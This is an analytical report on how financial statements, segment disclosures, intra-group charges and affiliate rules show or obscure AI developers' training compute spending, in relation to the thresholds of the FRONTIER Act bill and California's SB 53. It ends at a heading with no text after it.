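Before 2024, a US company could report a segment's revenue and profit and disclose little about the costs in between. ASU 2023-07, which the FASB issued in November 2023, requires a company to disclose each significant category of expense that it regularly gives to the decision maker and includes in the segment's profit. The company must also report the remaining costs as one amount and describe what they contain. These rules also apply to companies with only one segment. IFRS 8 has no equivalent general rule, although it requires companies to disclose certain items, such as depreciation, if they are part of the profit measure that the decision maker reviews.

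The amendment doesn't require a company to produce any new breakdown for its managers. If the chief executive doesn't regularly receive a figure for AI training, the company doesn't have to publish one.

The 2025 annual report of Alphabet, Google's parent company, shows how little the rule can add, because it gives no separate computing figure for either the cloud segment or the segment that contains Search and YouTube. It divides the cloud segment's costs into $22.1bn of employee compensation and $22.7bn of "other costs and expenses", which combines the segment's use of servers and data centres with office space, outside services, promotion and other items. For the segment that contains Search and YouTube, costs other than employee compensation are $158.2bn, of which $59.9bn is payments to partners, such as browser makers, that bring Google traffic.

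### Research expense and cost of revenue

The income statement for the whole group can also help separate training costs from inference costs, because companies usually classify costs by function. Training and experiments normally fall under research and development expense, which covers work on new or better products. Inference for customers normally falls under cost of revenue, which covers delivering what customers already use or buy.

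The cost of a single chip can appear in both research expense and cost of revenue. Under US rules, a company that buys equipment for research records it as an asset if the equipment has other future uses, as most AI chips do. The company then charges the depreciation to research expense while researchers use the chip, and to cost of revenue while the chip serves customers. Alphabet lists depreciation, energy and network capacity among the main components of both lines.

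The same work can produce different research expenses under international and US accounting rules. Under IAS 38, a company must record a development project's costs as an asset once it can show, among other things, that the project is technically feasible and likely to bring in money. It then expenses those costs over several years. Under US rules, companies generally expense research and development immediately, with some exceptions for software.

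The invented group's cluster costs $750m a year. With idle time spread over users, all training and experiments account for $375m of that, and running the models accounts for the rest. A reader who took the $375m of research expense as spending on general models would overstate that spending by $115m, the cost of training the advertising models. But US guidance excludes routine improvement of an existing product from research and development. If the group's accountants treat the constant retraining of advertising models as routine, research expense falls to $260m, which happens to equal the cost of developing general models. Readers of the accounts wouldn't know which approach the accountants had taken, and the choice wouldn't decide the legal question under the FRONTIER Act bill.

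Alphabet's research and development expense rose by $11.8bn in 2025, to $61.1bn. Higher employee compensation accounts for $6.9bn of the increase and depreciation for $2.4bn. The compensation figure includes part of a $2.1bn charge at Waymo, the group's robotaxi business, which was based on an estimated stock valuation. Because most of the increase in research expense came from pay, it is a poor measure of growth in training.

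The depreciation figure is more useful. Alphabet's total depreciation on property and equipment rose by $5.8bn, from $15.3bn to $21.1bn, so research accounted for about 41% of the increase. According to Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information*, depreciation appears in research expense and cost of revenue, so most of the rest presumably went to delivering products. This is probably the closest Alphabet's accounts come to separating research from serving users. But it applies only to the increase, and Alphabet doesn't report how much of the full $21.1bn belongs to research. The 41% also covers all of Alphabet's research, including advertising and robotaxis, and some depreciation of offices.

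Another US amendment, ASU 2024-03, is due to require companies to state how much employee compensation and depreciation each main expense line contains, starting with annual reports for 2027. Readers would then see the depreciation within Alphabet's research expense directly, but they still wouldn't have a figure for AI training.

### Where Alphabet puts its general models

Alphabet reports three segments. Google Services includes Search, advertising, YouTube and Android. Google Cloud sells computing and software to businesses, and Other Bets contains smaller companies such as Waymo. Alphabet reports the main cost of developing Gemini outside these segments, under "Alphabet-level activities", and describes the work as centralised research that supports its businesses.

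| Operating income or loss | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Services | $95.9bn | $121.3bn | $139.4bn |
| Google Cloud | $1.7bn | $6.1bn | $13.9bn |
| Other Bets | −$4.1bn | −$4.4bn | −$7.5bn |
| Alphabet-level activities | −$9.2bn | −$10.5bn | −$16.8bn |
| Group | $84.3bn | $112.4bn | $129.0bn |

Alphabet manages its servers, data centres and offices centrally and charges the segments for them, "generally based on usage, headcount, or revenue". It doesn't state which key applies to which cost, though usage for servers and headcount for offices seems the natural reading. In the invented group, the AI unit's share of the cluster ranged from 5% to 54% depending on which of those three keys was used.

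Leaving model development costs out of segment results makes the businesses that sell AI look more profitable. Google Cloud sells access to Gemini, but its $13.9bn profit excludes the Alphabet-level cost of developing it. If Alphabet divided the whole Alphabet-level loss between Google Services and Google Cloud by revenue, Google Cloud would bear about $2.5bn and earn $11.5bn. If it divided the loss by machine-learning compute, about half of which Google has said goes to the cloud division, Google Cloud would bear $8.4bn and earn $5.5bn. The loss also includes costs unrelated to AI, so neither figure is the segment's true profit, but the range shows how much the reported profit depends on leaving the cost unallocated.

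### Why the Alphabet-level loss isn't the cost of training

The heading, previously called "Corporate costs, unallocated", still contains corporate costs, including philanthropy, certain fines, and some finance, legal and personnel costs. Alphabet can also charge fines and damages to a segment. In the second quarter of 2026, for example, it charged $1.5bn of damages in a Swedish case to Google Services.

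Alphabet cut its workforce and office space in 2023 and 2024, and it also recorded the substantial majority of the resulting severance and office charges in Alphabet-level activities, outside the segments. The Alphabet-level loss in those years therefore includes large costs unrelated to training, and spending on AI may have grown faster than that loss did.

The line also includes Alphabet's gains and losses from hedging its revenue against changes in exchange rates. Without them, costs were $9.4bn in 2023, $10.8bn in 2024 and $16.6bn in 2025. The adjustment is small, but it lowers the growth between 2024 and 2025 from 59% to 55%.

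Even the AI portion covers more than training. It includes researchers' salaries and shares, and the computing they use for experiments and failed runs.

In other respects the line is too narrow, because it covers only "certain" shared research on AI. Even if all of the $16.6bn were research and development, it would be only 27% of the group's research expense. The rest is in the segments, and some of it surely pays for AI, such as training models that rank advertisements or adapting Gemini for office software. Waymo, which is part of Other Bets, trains driving models. Read literally, the FRONTIER Act bill would count all of that training.

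Moving staff can change the reported costs of Alphabet-level activities without changing Alphabet's total spending. In April 2024, Alphabet announced that it would combine the Google Research and Google DeepMind teams that built AI models. From the second quarter, it moved the associated costs from Google Services to Alphabet-level activities, without restating earlier periods. The 2023 figure therefore excludes those costs, while the 2024 figure includes them for nine months and the 2025 figure for the whole year.

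Finally, the line depends on depreciation, which lags far behind payments when a company is expanding. Alphabet spent $91.4bn on property and equipment in 2025, more than four times its depreciation for the year. It depreciates servers evenly over six years, starting only when they are ready for use. Capital spending reached $51.4bn in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). Alphabet doesn't evaluate segments using asset information, so it can't readily divide these purchases by segment from its management accounts, and outsiders can't divide them at all.

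### What the line can settle

An imprecise figure may be enough to show that a company is above a limit. The FRONTIER Act bill's top tier starts at $10bn of development spending over 36 months. Alphabet's losses from Alphabet-level activities totaled $27.3bn in 2024 and 2025, and according to its annual report, they "primarily reflect expenses related to our shared AI research and development". If "primarily" means more than half, the AI expenses were at least $13.7bn in only two years.

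This conclusion is safer because correcting the line's main weaknesses would raise the total. The line counts depreciation on chips instead of their purchase price, which is higher because purchases have been growing so quickly, and it leaves out AI development in the segments. Shared research could in theory include some AI work that isn't "development" under the bill, but more than a quarter of the $13.7bn would have to fall outside the definition to bring the total under $10bn.

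The loss on this line has kept growing, reaching $11.2bn in the first half of 2026, up 75% from $6.4bn a year earlier (Alphabet, 2026). Excluding hedging, the costs rose by 70%.

It would be harder to tell whether a similar laboratory with a tenth of Alphabet's spending exceeded the bill's lower limit of $1bn. If it reported $2.7bn of central costs over two years and called them "primarily" AI research, the same reasoning would give at least $1.4bn. That is only $0.4bn above the limit, so the allocation of corporate costs could easily determine whether the laboratory exceeded it. None of these figures would help apply a limit on training operations to any company, because accounts don't show which model the computing produced.

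### SpaceX's AI segment

SpaceX does report an AI segment, but it contains several businesses. The company published its registration statement in May 2026 and filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 1 June. *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026), a davemanuel.com commentary on the May version, gives the following results for 2025, where EBITDA is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation.

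| Segment | Revenue | EBITDA | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | $4.1bn | $0.7bn | $3.8bn |
| Connectivity (Starlink) | $11.4bn | $7.2bn | $4.2bn |
| AI | $3.2bn | −$1.2bn | $12.7bn |
| Total | $18.7bn | $6.6bn | $20.7bn |

SpaceX's AI segment brought in 17% of revenue and accounted for 61% of capital spending. An outsider who allocated capital spending in proportion to revenue would have assigned AI about $3.6bn, less than a third of the reported figure. AI's share was even larger in the first quarter of 2026, at $7.72bn of the $10.1bn total, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* (2026).

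Less than half of the segment's revenue in 2025 came from AI products. The segment includes X, the social network formerly called Twitter. According to fundaai, an investment newsletter, the segment earned $1.84bn from advertising and $1.36bn from AI solutions and infrastructure. Its $12.7bn of capital spending may also include servers for X, although the chips for xAI's Grok models probably account for most of it.

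xAI's group made most of the segment's 2025 purchases before xAI joined SpaceX in February 2026. SpaceX reports them as its own because Elon Musk already controlled both companies, and accounting rules treat companies under common control as if they had always been combined. fundaai warns that 2025 therefore wasn't a normal year of operation for the combined business. The merger date matters less for the FRONTIER Act bill, which adds up the spending of affiliates, because the two companies would probably have been affiliates before the merger too.

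The segment's accounts allow two rough totals for 2025. Adding its operating loss of $6.4bn to its revenue of $3.2bn gives operating costs of about $9.6bn. For a figure closer to the money paid, one can leave out depreciation and add capital spending:

$3.2bn revenue + $1.2bn EBITDA loss + $12.7bn capital spending ≈ $17.2bn

The second total is almost twice the first, for the same reason that payments exceeded write-offs in the invented group's first three years. Both totals include the cost of running X and answering Grok's users. SpaceX's EBITDA may also leave out other items, such as share-based pay, so the $17.2bn is approximate. Deriving a figure for AI development from either total would require an allocation that the segment table doesn't contain.

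### Whose spending the rented chips represent

Since May 2026, the AI segment has also included capacity rented to Anthropic. The full rent is $1.25bn a month, or $15bn a year, which is more than four times the segment's 2025 revenue and nearly as much as the Space and Connectivity segments earned together. Once Anthropic is paying the full rent, the AI segment's results will depend more on renting out capacity than on Grok.

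Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing shows its AI infrastructure* argues that the deal makes the computing a business independent of the models that run on it, and describes the capacity as "dormant" before the deal. If that is right, some of SpaceX's chip spending went to capacity that Grok didn't need. But a company can have spare chips because it bought too many or because it has just moved its training to a newer site, as SpaceX did, and its intention when it bought the chips would be different in each case.

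That intention could decide how the purchases count under the FRONTIER Act bill. If an agency classifies a purchase by its purpose when the company pays, chips bought to train Grok would remain SpaceX's development spending for 36 months, no matter who uses them later. The AI segment spent about $20.4bn on capital projects in 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, before the agreement with Anthropic began. Under that approach, if just under half of this spending was for development, SpaceX would pass $10bn on these purchases alone.

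Classifying the chips by their use over time gives a much lower figure. For example, a chip might enter service in May 2025 and last five years. If SpaceX rents it to Anthropic from May 2026 to May 2029, SpaceX can use it for its own models for at most two of the five years. No more than 40% of the price could then count as SpaceX's own development, and less if SpaceX also used the chip to answer users' questions. The $20.4bn excludes salaries, operating costs and 2024 purchases, which might still bring SpaceX into the top tier.

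Anthropic's expenditure is the rent, which would total $45bn over 36 months at the full rate. Development would account for more than $10bn of that if it used more than about 22% of the capacity. This share is uncertain because Anthropic said it wanted the first site mainly to serve customers. The uncertainty hardly affects Anthropic's tier, because its other research computing would reach $10bn within about a year at the rate of early 2026.

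The income statement is a better guide to this arrangement than capital spending. When SpaceX rents a chip to Anthropic, the chip's depreciation is a cost of earning rent and belongs in SpaceX's cost of revenue. If Anthropic uses the chip for research, the rent belongs in Anthropic's research expense. A test based on research expense would therefore assign the development to Anthropic alone, while one based on capital spending could count the chip twice.

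Selling chips outright is simpler. Alphabet began recognising revenue from sales of complete TPU systems in the second quarter of 2026. It treats the hardware as inventory and records its cost as cost of revenue when the systems are sold, so they don't enter its capital spending. A buyer that trains models on them can count the price it paid.

### Amazon, Microsoft and Meta

Amazon, Microsoft and Meta don't report a segment for general AI models either. Amazon's segments are North America, International and its cloud business, AWS. The "technology and infrastructure" line in its income statement combines the pay of research staff with the cost of the servers that AWS rents to customers. Readers therefore can't use the usual distinction between research expense and cost of revenue to estimate Amazon's training costs. Amazon does report additions to property and equipment by segment, which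 Alphabet doesn't. But AWS uses its chips for outside customers, including Anthropic, as well as for Amazon's own models.

Microsoft spreads its AI products over three segments. It reports cost of revenue and operating expenses for each, so readers can see where the cost of delivering services is rising, but it doesn't allocate assets to segments. Microsoft also owns part of OpenAI and records its share of OpenAI's losses in other income and expense, outside all three segments. Some of the cost of training OpenAI's models therefore reaches Microsoft's accounts without appearing in any segment or in research expense.

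Meta has two segments. Family of Apps contains Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and Reality Labs makes headsets and glasses. Most of the cost of Meta's general models falls in Family of Apps, together with the advertising business and its ranking models. Family of Apps earns so much that a very expensive training programme would show up only as slower growth in profit. Because Reality Labs is a separate segment, Meta has reported its losses since the end of 2021, and investors have followed them closely. Meta reports no equivalent figure for Meta Superintelligence Labs.

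### Companies that publish a split

Companies that mainly build AI models disclose more about how they use their computing. Anthropic's prospectus has the most informative figures because it gives the total cost of the company's computing and how much of that went to serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that about two-thirds of the compute cost in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use.

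The best-known split for OpenAI is an outside estimate by Epoch AI, which estimates that the company spent $5bn on research and development computing in 2024 and roughly $2bn on inference. Research and development accounted for about 70% of the total, close to Anthropic's share two years later. The two categories may not match, however, because Anthropic's figure includes internal use, such as employees running Claude to write software. Epoch AI also had to work from press reports about OpenAI's finances.

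Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, published prospectuses before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. Both companies itemise computing within research expense and report computing for customers under cost of sales. This split is easier to document because they rent most of their computing, so they have invoices for the hours and don't have to estimate how fast chips lose value. Computing services made up about 70% of Zhipu's research and development expense in 2024.

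Zhipu's entire research expense that year was about 2.2bn yuan, or roughly $300m. A company spending at that level would stay below the FRONTIER Act bill's threshold of $1bn over 36 months even if all of its research expense counted, so it would not need to divide the total. But Zhipu's spending was growing quickly, and a few years of such growth would make the division matter.

All these splits separate research from service, which isn't quite the same as separating training from inference. Research includes the inference done during reinforcement learning, and service can include training, for example when a developer fine-tunes a model for a single paying client. A company can also count the cost of answering free users as marketing, which is neither research nor service.

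Companies have an incentive to classify computing as research instead of as a cost of serving customers, because doing so raises gross margin, which investors watch. In the first half of 2026, moving $500m from service to research would have lowered Anthropic's reported cost of serving customers by 21% without changing its total bill. A limit on development spending creates the opposite incentive, because classifying the same $500m as research would bring a company closer to the limit. It would be awkward for a developer to describe the computing to investors as research and then to a regulator as inference.

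## Charges between a parent and its AI subsidiary

Some AI laboratories are wholly owned subsidiaries that publish their own accounts. These accounts cover one legal entity, whereas a segment note covers a mixture of businesses. But if the parent owns the chips, the subsidiary's accounts include only the computing that the parent charges it for.

Suppose the invented group moves model development into a subsidiary with a payroll of $100m a year, while the parent keeps the cluster and the customers. Development still uses 135m of the 390m busy hours. With five-year write-offs and the cost of idle time spread over all users, this use costs the group $260m a year, or $779m over 36 months.

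| What the parent charges for | Computing in the subsidiary's accounts over 36 months | Subsidiary's total costs over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, power, upkeep and cluster staff | $779m | $1,079m |
| Power, upkeep and cluster staff only | $156m | $456m |
| Nothing | $0 | $300m |

The cluster runs the same jobs in all three cases. The group's consolidated accounts are also the same, because consolidation cancels charges between group members. But someone with only the subsidiary's accounts couldn't tell the last case from a laboratory that used hardly any computing.

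### Prices that satisfy a tax authority

Tax rules limit how parents can set these charges, because the charges affect how much tax the group pays in each country. Most tax authorities apply the arm's-length principle, under which companies in a group must charge each other what unrelated companies would have agreed in similar circumstances. When a subsidiary does research for its parent, the group often uses a cost-plus charge, in which the parent repays the subsidiary's costs plus a mark-up.

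OpenAI pays its British subsidiary on this basis, according to Világgazdaság's *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026). The subsidiary had revenue of £293m in 2025 and a pre-tax profit of £31.7m, although OpenAI as a whole made large losses. These figures imply costs of about £261m and a mark-up of around 12%. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, puts staff costs at £258m for an average of 110 employees.

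That leaves roughly £3m for everything else. Even if the subsidiary spent none of that on offices, it could rent only a little over 200 chips for a year at $2 an hour. OpenAI's London researchers almost certainly use more than that, so the American parent must pay for most or all of their computing.

A tax authority could accept such an arrangement. Suppose the hypothetical subsidiary earns a 10% mark-up on its payroll. If the parent lends it the chips free of charge, the subsidiary has costs of $100m a year and receives $110m. If the parent charges it $260m for computing and then repays that charge without a mark-up, the subsidiary has costs of $360m and receives $370m. The taxable profit is $10m either way, but the recorded costs are 3.6 times as high in the second case.

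The authority might object that the mark-up should apply to the computing too, which would raise the profit to $36m. The two sides would then be disputing how much profit belongs in the subsidiary's country. They could settle that by agreeing on a higher mark-up on the payroll, which would still leave the computing out of the accounts.

A parent that charges its subsidiary for every hour of computing may charge more than the hours cost, because an arm's-length price normally includes a profit for the supplier. At an outside rental price of $3 an hour, the subsidiary would pay $405m a year for computing that costs the group $260m.

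### When a subsidiary sells shares

American securities guidance comes closer to requiring the full cost. Topic 1.B of the *Codification of Staff Accounting Bulletins*, published by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), covers a subsidiary that plans to sell shares to the public and whose parent has paid some of its expenses. SEC staff generally expect the subsidiary's past income statements to include all its costs of doing business, such as salaries, rent and depreciation.

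The same guidance applies to carve-out accounts, which companies prepare for a business they are separating from a larger group. According to PwC, these accounts should include costs that others incurred on the business's behalf, and the business records some of the parent's costs through allocation adjustments.

The SEC staff expect a company to trace expenses to the subsidiary where practicable. Otherwise, they accept a "reasonable method", such as incremental or proportional allocation. In the invented group, a proportional method gives $260m a year. An incremental method counts only what the parent would have saved without the subsidiary. If the parent would have bought the same cluster anyway, that is at most the $52m share of running costs. If it would have bought a smaller one, the incremental cost could be close to the $260m. The company has to explain its method in the notes and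 assert that the method is reasonable.

The staff also want the notes to estimate, where practicable, what the subsidiary's expenses would have been if it were independent. They reason that agreements between related companies are "by definition not at arms length" and can change at any time. The hypothetical subsidiary might therefore report $260m in its income statement and $405m in a note. A regulator would learn much more from those two figures than from a tax charge, but the income statement would show the chips' depreciation, not their purchase price.

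The guidance also doesn't fully cover financing costs. The SEC staff haven't insisted that a subsidiary's accounts include interest on loans from its parent if the parent hadn't previously charged any, partly because it is hard to tell how much of the subsidiary's funding is debt. A laboratory whose parent financed its computing with an interest-free loan could therefore report lower costs than one that borrowed from a bank. A wholly owned laboratory that never sells shares may not have to produce such accounts.

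### Google DeepMind's British accounts

Google's main AI laboratory includes a British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited. According to its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, the company received £1,325m from other Alphabet companies for research and development, at a price that includes a margin. Its administrative expenses were £1,114m, of which £1,012m was staff and related costs charged by other Alphabet companies. Those companies employ the staff, so DeepMind Technologies has no employees of its own.

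The subsidiary also owns almost no computers. Its IT equipment originally cost £709,000, and it has written off the whole amount. In 2024 it reported using 7.4m kWh of electricity and heating, an average of about 0.84 megawatts. An Nvidia H100 draws up to 0.7 kilowatts, so all of that energy would power only about 1,200 of them. Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the whole laboratory's computing capacity at the end of 2025 was the equivalent of 1.0 million H100s. The laboratory's training must therefore run on machines that belong to other parts of Alphabet.

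The company could still be paying for the use of those machines, but its accounts have no line for computing. They don't itemise about £102m of its 2024 expenses. Even if all of that went on computing, it would have rented only about 15,000 H100s for the year at $1 an hour, well below the market price.

The unexplained amount was much larger in 2023, at about £564m. The directors attribute the fall in expenses in 2024 to lower charges from the group, yet charges for staff and related costs rose by £186m. Alphabet therefore seems to have cut its charges for something else by several hundred million pounds. Computing is an obvious candidate, but outsiders can't confirm it because DeepMind uses an exemption from disclosing transactions with other wholly owned Alphabet companies.

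Revenue exceeded administrative expenses by about 10% in 2023 and 19% in 2024. The lower margin in 2023 is weak evidence that Alphabet repaid some of that year's costs with little or no mark-up, as groups sometimes do with costs that a subsidiary only passes on. The margin doesn't show what those costs were.

The accounts therefore don't show how much computing DeepMind used, and they don't rule out a charge for some of it. DeepMind's expenses fell by a fifth in 2024, but that may reflect a change in what the group charged for rather than a drop in AI development.

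The British company's accounts also cover only part of the laboratory. Google combined DeepMind with its Google Brain team in 2023, but the directors state that this did not affect the British company's operations. Another company may also own the results of its research. In its 2019 accounts, DeepMind reported transferring intellectual property to another member of the group that October, at a book value of zero.

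### DeepSeek's hours at an assumed price

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that had built computing clusters for its own trading research. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model gives a training cost of $5.576m. DeepSeek calculated this figure by multiplying 2.788m hours on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, so it wasn't a charge from High-Flyer.

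This figure is based on rental prices, so it doesn't depend on what either company charged the other. Readers can recalculate it using a different price. At $3, for example, the cost would be $8.4m.

But the reported figure differs from what the two companies spent. V3's cluster of 2,048 chips would take about 57 days to provide the hours. At an illustrative $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost $61m, eleven times the reported amount.

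DeepSeek stated that its figure covered only the official training of V3 and excluded earlier research and experiments. If some of that research ran on High-Flyer's machines at High-Flyer's expense, it would be missing from a DeepSeek spending total both because DeepSeek counted only the official training and because another company paid. A rule that combines the two companies' spending would address only the second reason.

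### Who counts as an affiliate

California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act bill both count a developer's affiliates toward its total, but they define affiliates differently. Under SB 53, an affiliate is a person that controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another, "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". This covers a parent that owns a laboratory directly or through a chain of holding companies.

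The July U.S. House text of the bill leaves the word "directly" out of its definition of an affiliate. The definition covers an entity that "controls another entity through an intermediary", or that is controlled by or under common control with another entity "through such intermediary". Under a literal reading, a parent that holds its laboratory's shares directly isn't the laboratory's affiliate.

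The omission makes no practical difference for DeepMind, because Alphabet controls DeepMind Technologies through at least one intermediary, DeepMind Holdings Limited. The invented parent owns its subsidiary directly, so on the literal reading the parent is not an affiliate. The subsidiary would then count only its own spending, which is $300m over 36 months if the parent lends it the chips. Inserting an empty holding company between the two would make the parent an affiliate.

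Congress would have little apparent reason to want that result. The drafters probably shortened the usual phrase, which appears in California's law, and a court could read direct control into the definition to avoid an absurd distinction. A developer facing a penalty of up to $1m a day would argue that it is entitled to rely on the definition's wording. A court seems more likely to adopt the broader reading, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding "directly or indirectly".

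Neither definition specifies what counts as control. A majority of votes would normally be enough. For a smaller share, a regulator might draw on American securities rules, which define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies through shares, contracts or other means. Under that definition, a computing supplier with 25% of the votes and a veto over the developer's budget might be an affiliate, while a passive investor with 40% might not.

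### What adding affiliates together achieves

If the hypothetical parent and its subsidiary are affiliates, the parent's charge no longer affects the total. All three rows of the earlier table then give the same group cost for model development, $1,079m over 36 months including the payroll. Counting the chips' purchase price instead of their write-offs raises the total to $1,494m, whatever the parent charges.

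The companies must cancel their internal payments before adding up. In the version where the parent charges for computing and repays it, development costs the group $360m a year, consisting of $260m for the cluster and $100m for the payroll. But the subsidiary also pays the parent $260m for computing, and the parent pays the subsidiary $370m for research. Adding every payment that someone could attribute to AI development would give $990m for the same work:

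$260m (cluster) + $360m (subsidiary's costs) + $370m (research fee) = $990m

The bill doesn't mention internal payments. Its word "collectively" is probably enough to exclude them, since a group doesn't spend money by moving it between its own companies. Revenue from within a group raises the same problem. DeepMind Technologies' revenue of £1,325m would by itself exceed California's revenue threshold, although the money came from within Alphabet.

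Combining the companies also makes it harder to divide costs between activities. The subsidiary only developed models, so on its own it could count all its costs. Including the parent adds a cluster that also serves users and handles advertising, so the group has to decide again which of the 390m busy hours were development. If training the advertising models counts as development, the group's total development cost rises from $1,079m to $1,425m.

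For a spending test, then, an affiliate rule settles which companies to include but leaves the cluster log as important as before.

### An investor that supplies the computing

Microsoft supplies much of OpenAI's computing but owns only a minority stake in it. Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* describes leaked accounts in which OpenAI's research and development expense for 2025 was $19.18bn, of which $10.59bn went to Microsoft. Digitec's *Leaked figures show* (2026) puts OpenAI's total payments to Microsoft at $17.2bn, including about $6bn for processing prompts.

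OpenAI's payments are much more informative than DeepMind's accounts. Because Microsoft is a separate company, it charges OpenAI for computing, and OpenAI records the expense by function. Digitec describes the $10.6bn as the cost of training new models, but Jacobs calls it research and development, which can also include experiments and internal use. If nearly all of it counts as development, OpenAI passed the bill's $10bn limit in a single year on its payments to Microsoft alone. OpenAI's tier would then be the same whether or not Microsoft was an affiliate.

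The price used to value compute could matter a great deal for a smaller developer. Suppose the hypothetical subsidiary became independent and rented its 405m hours from a cloud company that owned 30% of its shares. At the market price of $3 an hour, it would spend $1,515m over 36 months, including payroll. If the investor charged half that price in return for its shares, the total would be $908m, just below the bill's lower limit. The investor wouldn't be an affiliate unless it controlled the developer, so its own spending on the chips wouldn't count. Valuing the hours at the market price would remove the effect of the discount.

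Computing credits are easier to deal with. If a developer gives an investor shares in return for $1bn of credits, it has given up something of value, so using the credits is a cost even though the developer pays no cash. The bill's words "paid or incurred" seem broad enough to include that cost.

Affiliation also affects the revenue part of the bill's test, which a laboratory with no sales cannot meet on its own. If a large company controls the laboratory, the company's revenue counts, and the laboratory enters an upper tier if development spending is high enough. But if five large companies each own 20% and none has control, none of their revenue counts, no matter how much computing they supply together.

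### Joint development

Two companies can develop a model together without either controlling the other. If each spends $600m over 36 months, the project costs $1.2bn but neither partner reaches $1bn. Affiliate rules don't combine their spending, because a contract to work together doesn't normally give one partner control of the other.

Casper and colleagues would treat several legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer. They want to stop companies from splitting a project to stay under a limit, for example by having one partner openly release a half-trained model for the other to finish. Their definition would combine the partners' budgets, but someone would still have to decide which of their costs belonged to the project. It also wouldn't cover two companies that cooperate without an agreement.

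A limit on operations is harder to avoid this way. Suppose one partner pretrains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and the other applies reinforcement learning with 4 × 10^25. Neither performs 10^26 operations alone, but California's law and the bill both add later training to the original run. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the second partner has probably trained a frontier model. The first partner may have done so too, depending on whether a court sees the two stages as one joint training effort.

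If two partners each hold half the votes in a jointly owned company, neither can direct it alone. The company would count the computing it pays for, but computing that its owners supplied for free might not appear in anyone's total. A definition of control that included joint control would close this gap.

### A merger during the counting period

The bill doesn't specify how to count spending when two companies became affiliates partway through the 36-month counting period. The monthly calculation could include everything they spent in those 36 months, or only what they spent after becoming affiliates.

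Suppose two developers each spend a steady $600m over every 36 months, and one buys the other. If the acquired company's past spending counts, the combined total is $1.2bn on the first day of the next month, and the buyer enters the large tier provided it also has enough revenue. If only the acquired company's spending since the purchase counts, the buyer starts with its own $600m, adds about $17m a month, and reaches $1bn two years after the purchase.

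The bill's wording fits the first calculation somewhat better, because it covers spending by the developer and its affiliates over the whole period, without limiting the total to the months when they were affiliated. Ordinary consolidated accounts follow the second, since a buyer normally includes an acquired company's costs only from the date of purchase. A developer that took its figure straight from those accounts could therefore miss up to 36 months of the acquired company's spending.

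If a group sells a laboratory and only current affiliates count, the laboratory's past spending leaves the group's total at the next monthly calculation, even though the group may keep the models that the money paid for. Counting what each affiliate spent while it belonged to the group would prevent this, but the group would need records from a company it no longer controls.

California's law has the same ambiguity, but the delay is shorter because its revenue test covers only the preceding calendar year. If a group with $8bn in annual revenue buys a small frontier developer in July 2026, the developer becomes large immediately if the group's 2025 revenue counts, or in January 2027 if only revenue after the purchase counts.

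## How an allocation can be checked

Suppose the invented group reports that it spent $1,194m on AI development over 36 months. It multiplied the $3,450m it paid for the cluster by 135/390, development's share of the hours spent running jobs. An auditor can check the figure by tracing it through the underlying records.

| Record | What it can confirm | What it can't confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold calculation | The arithmetic, the months covered, the companies included and the removal of internal charges | That the inputs are right |
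| Written allocation rule | That the group used one method throughout and, if the rule has a reliable date, chose it before knowing the result | That the law requires this method |
| Job records | Who ran each job, when, and on how many chips | What the job was for |
| Chip inventory | How many chips the group had, of which types and since when | What the chips did |
| Purchase invoices and bank payments | What the group paid, when and to whom | Which activity used the chips |
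| Cloud invoices | How much capacity the group rented and at what price | Which jobs ran on it, if any |

The auditor can also check some of these records against one another. The group's 50,000 chips provide 438m hours a year, so its job hours and idle hours must add up to that number. If they come to only 400m, part of the log is missing. Invoices are the strongest evidence among these records because other companies issued them, and the auditor can ask those companies to confirm the amounts.

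An auditor who works backwards from the reported figure will find costs that the group shouldn't have included, but not a cluster that the group left out, because nothing in the figure leads to it. To find an omitted cluster, the auditor has to start with the invoices and the inventory and check that the calculation accounts for every chip. Auditors of company accounts work in both directions, but starting from the records matters more for a spending limit, where the main concern is a total that is too low.

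Neither check detects a wrong label. If the group relabels 25m hours of development as inference, the log still adds up to 438m hours and the payments still match the invoices.

### What a job was for

A scheduler can run a job without information about its purpose. *System architecture*, a technical page on AI clusters, describes how a user starts a training job on Kubernetes, a common system for running programs across many machines. The user writes a training script, fills in a template with the script's location and the resources the job needs, and submits the template. A queueing program then holds the job until enough resources are free.

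An auditor can therefore use the job's record to find the script, and the script to find the data and checkpoints it used, provided the company kept the version of the script that ran. On clusters that use Slurm, the whole training job crashes when one machine does, so a long training run can leave many job records that the auditor has to piece together.

Even the script may not show whether a job should count as training or inference. A program that generates a million answers could be doing reinforcement learning, producing synthetic data, testing a model or serving a customer. The auditor has to find out what happened to the answers, especially whether a training job read them.

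Experiments are the hardest to check, because many produce nothing that is still in use. An auditor who traces a released model back through its checkpoints will miss them. This barely affects a count of the model's operations, which mostly excludes experiments, but the FRONTIER Act bill's spending test includes them. Experiments make up a third of the invented group's development hours, or $398m of the $1,194m.

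The best evidence of an experiment's purpose is probably what the researchers wrote when they requested the chips. Laboratories short of compute are likely to have these requests on file. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter and that researchers could request extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings. A request that a manager approved before the experiment is better evidence than a label that an accountant chose months later, although the researchers may have used the chips for something else.

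### Why audited accounts aren't enough

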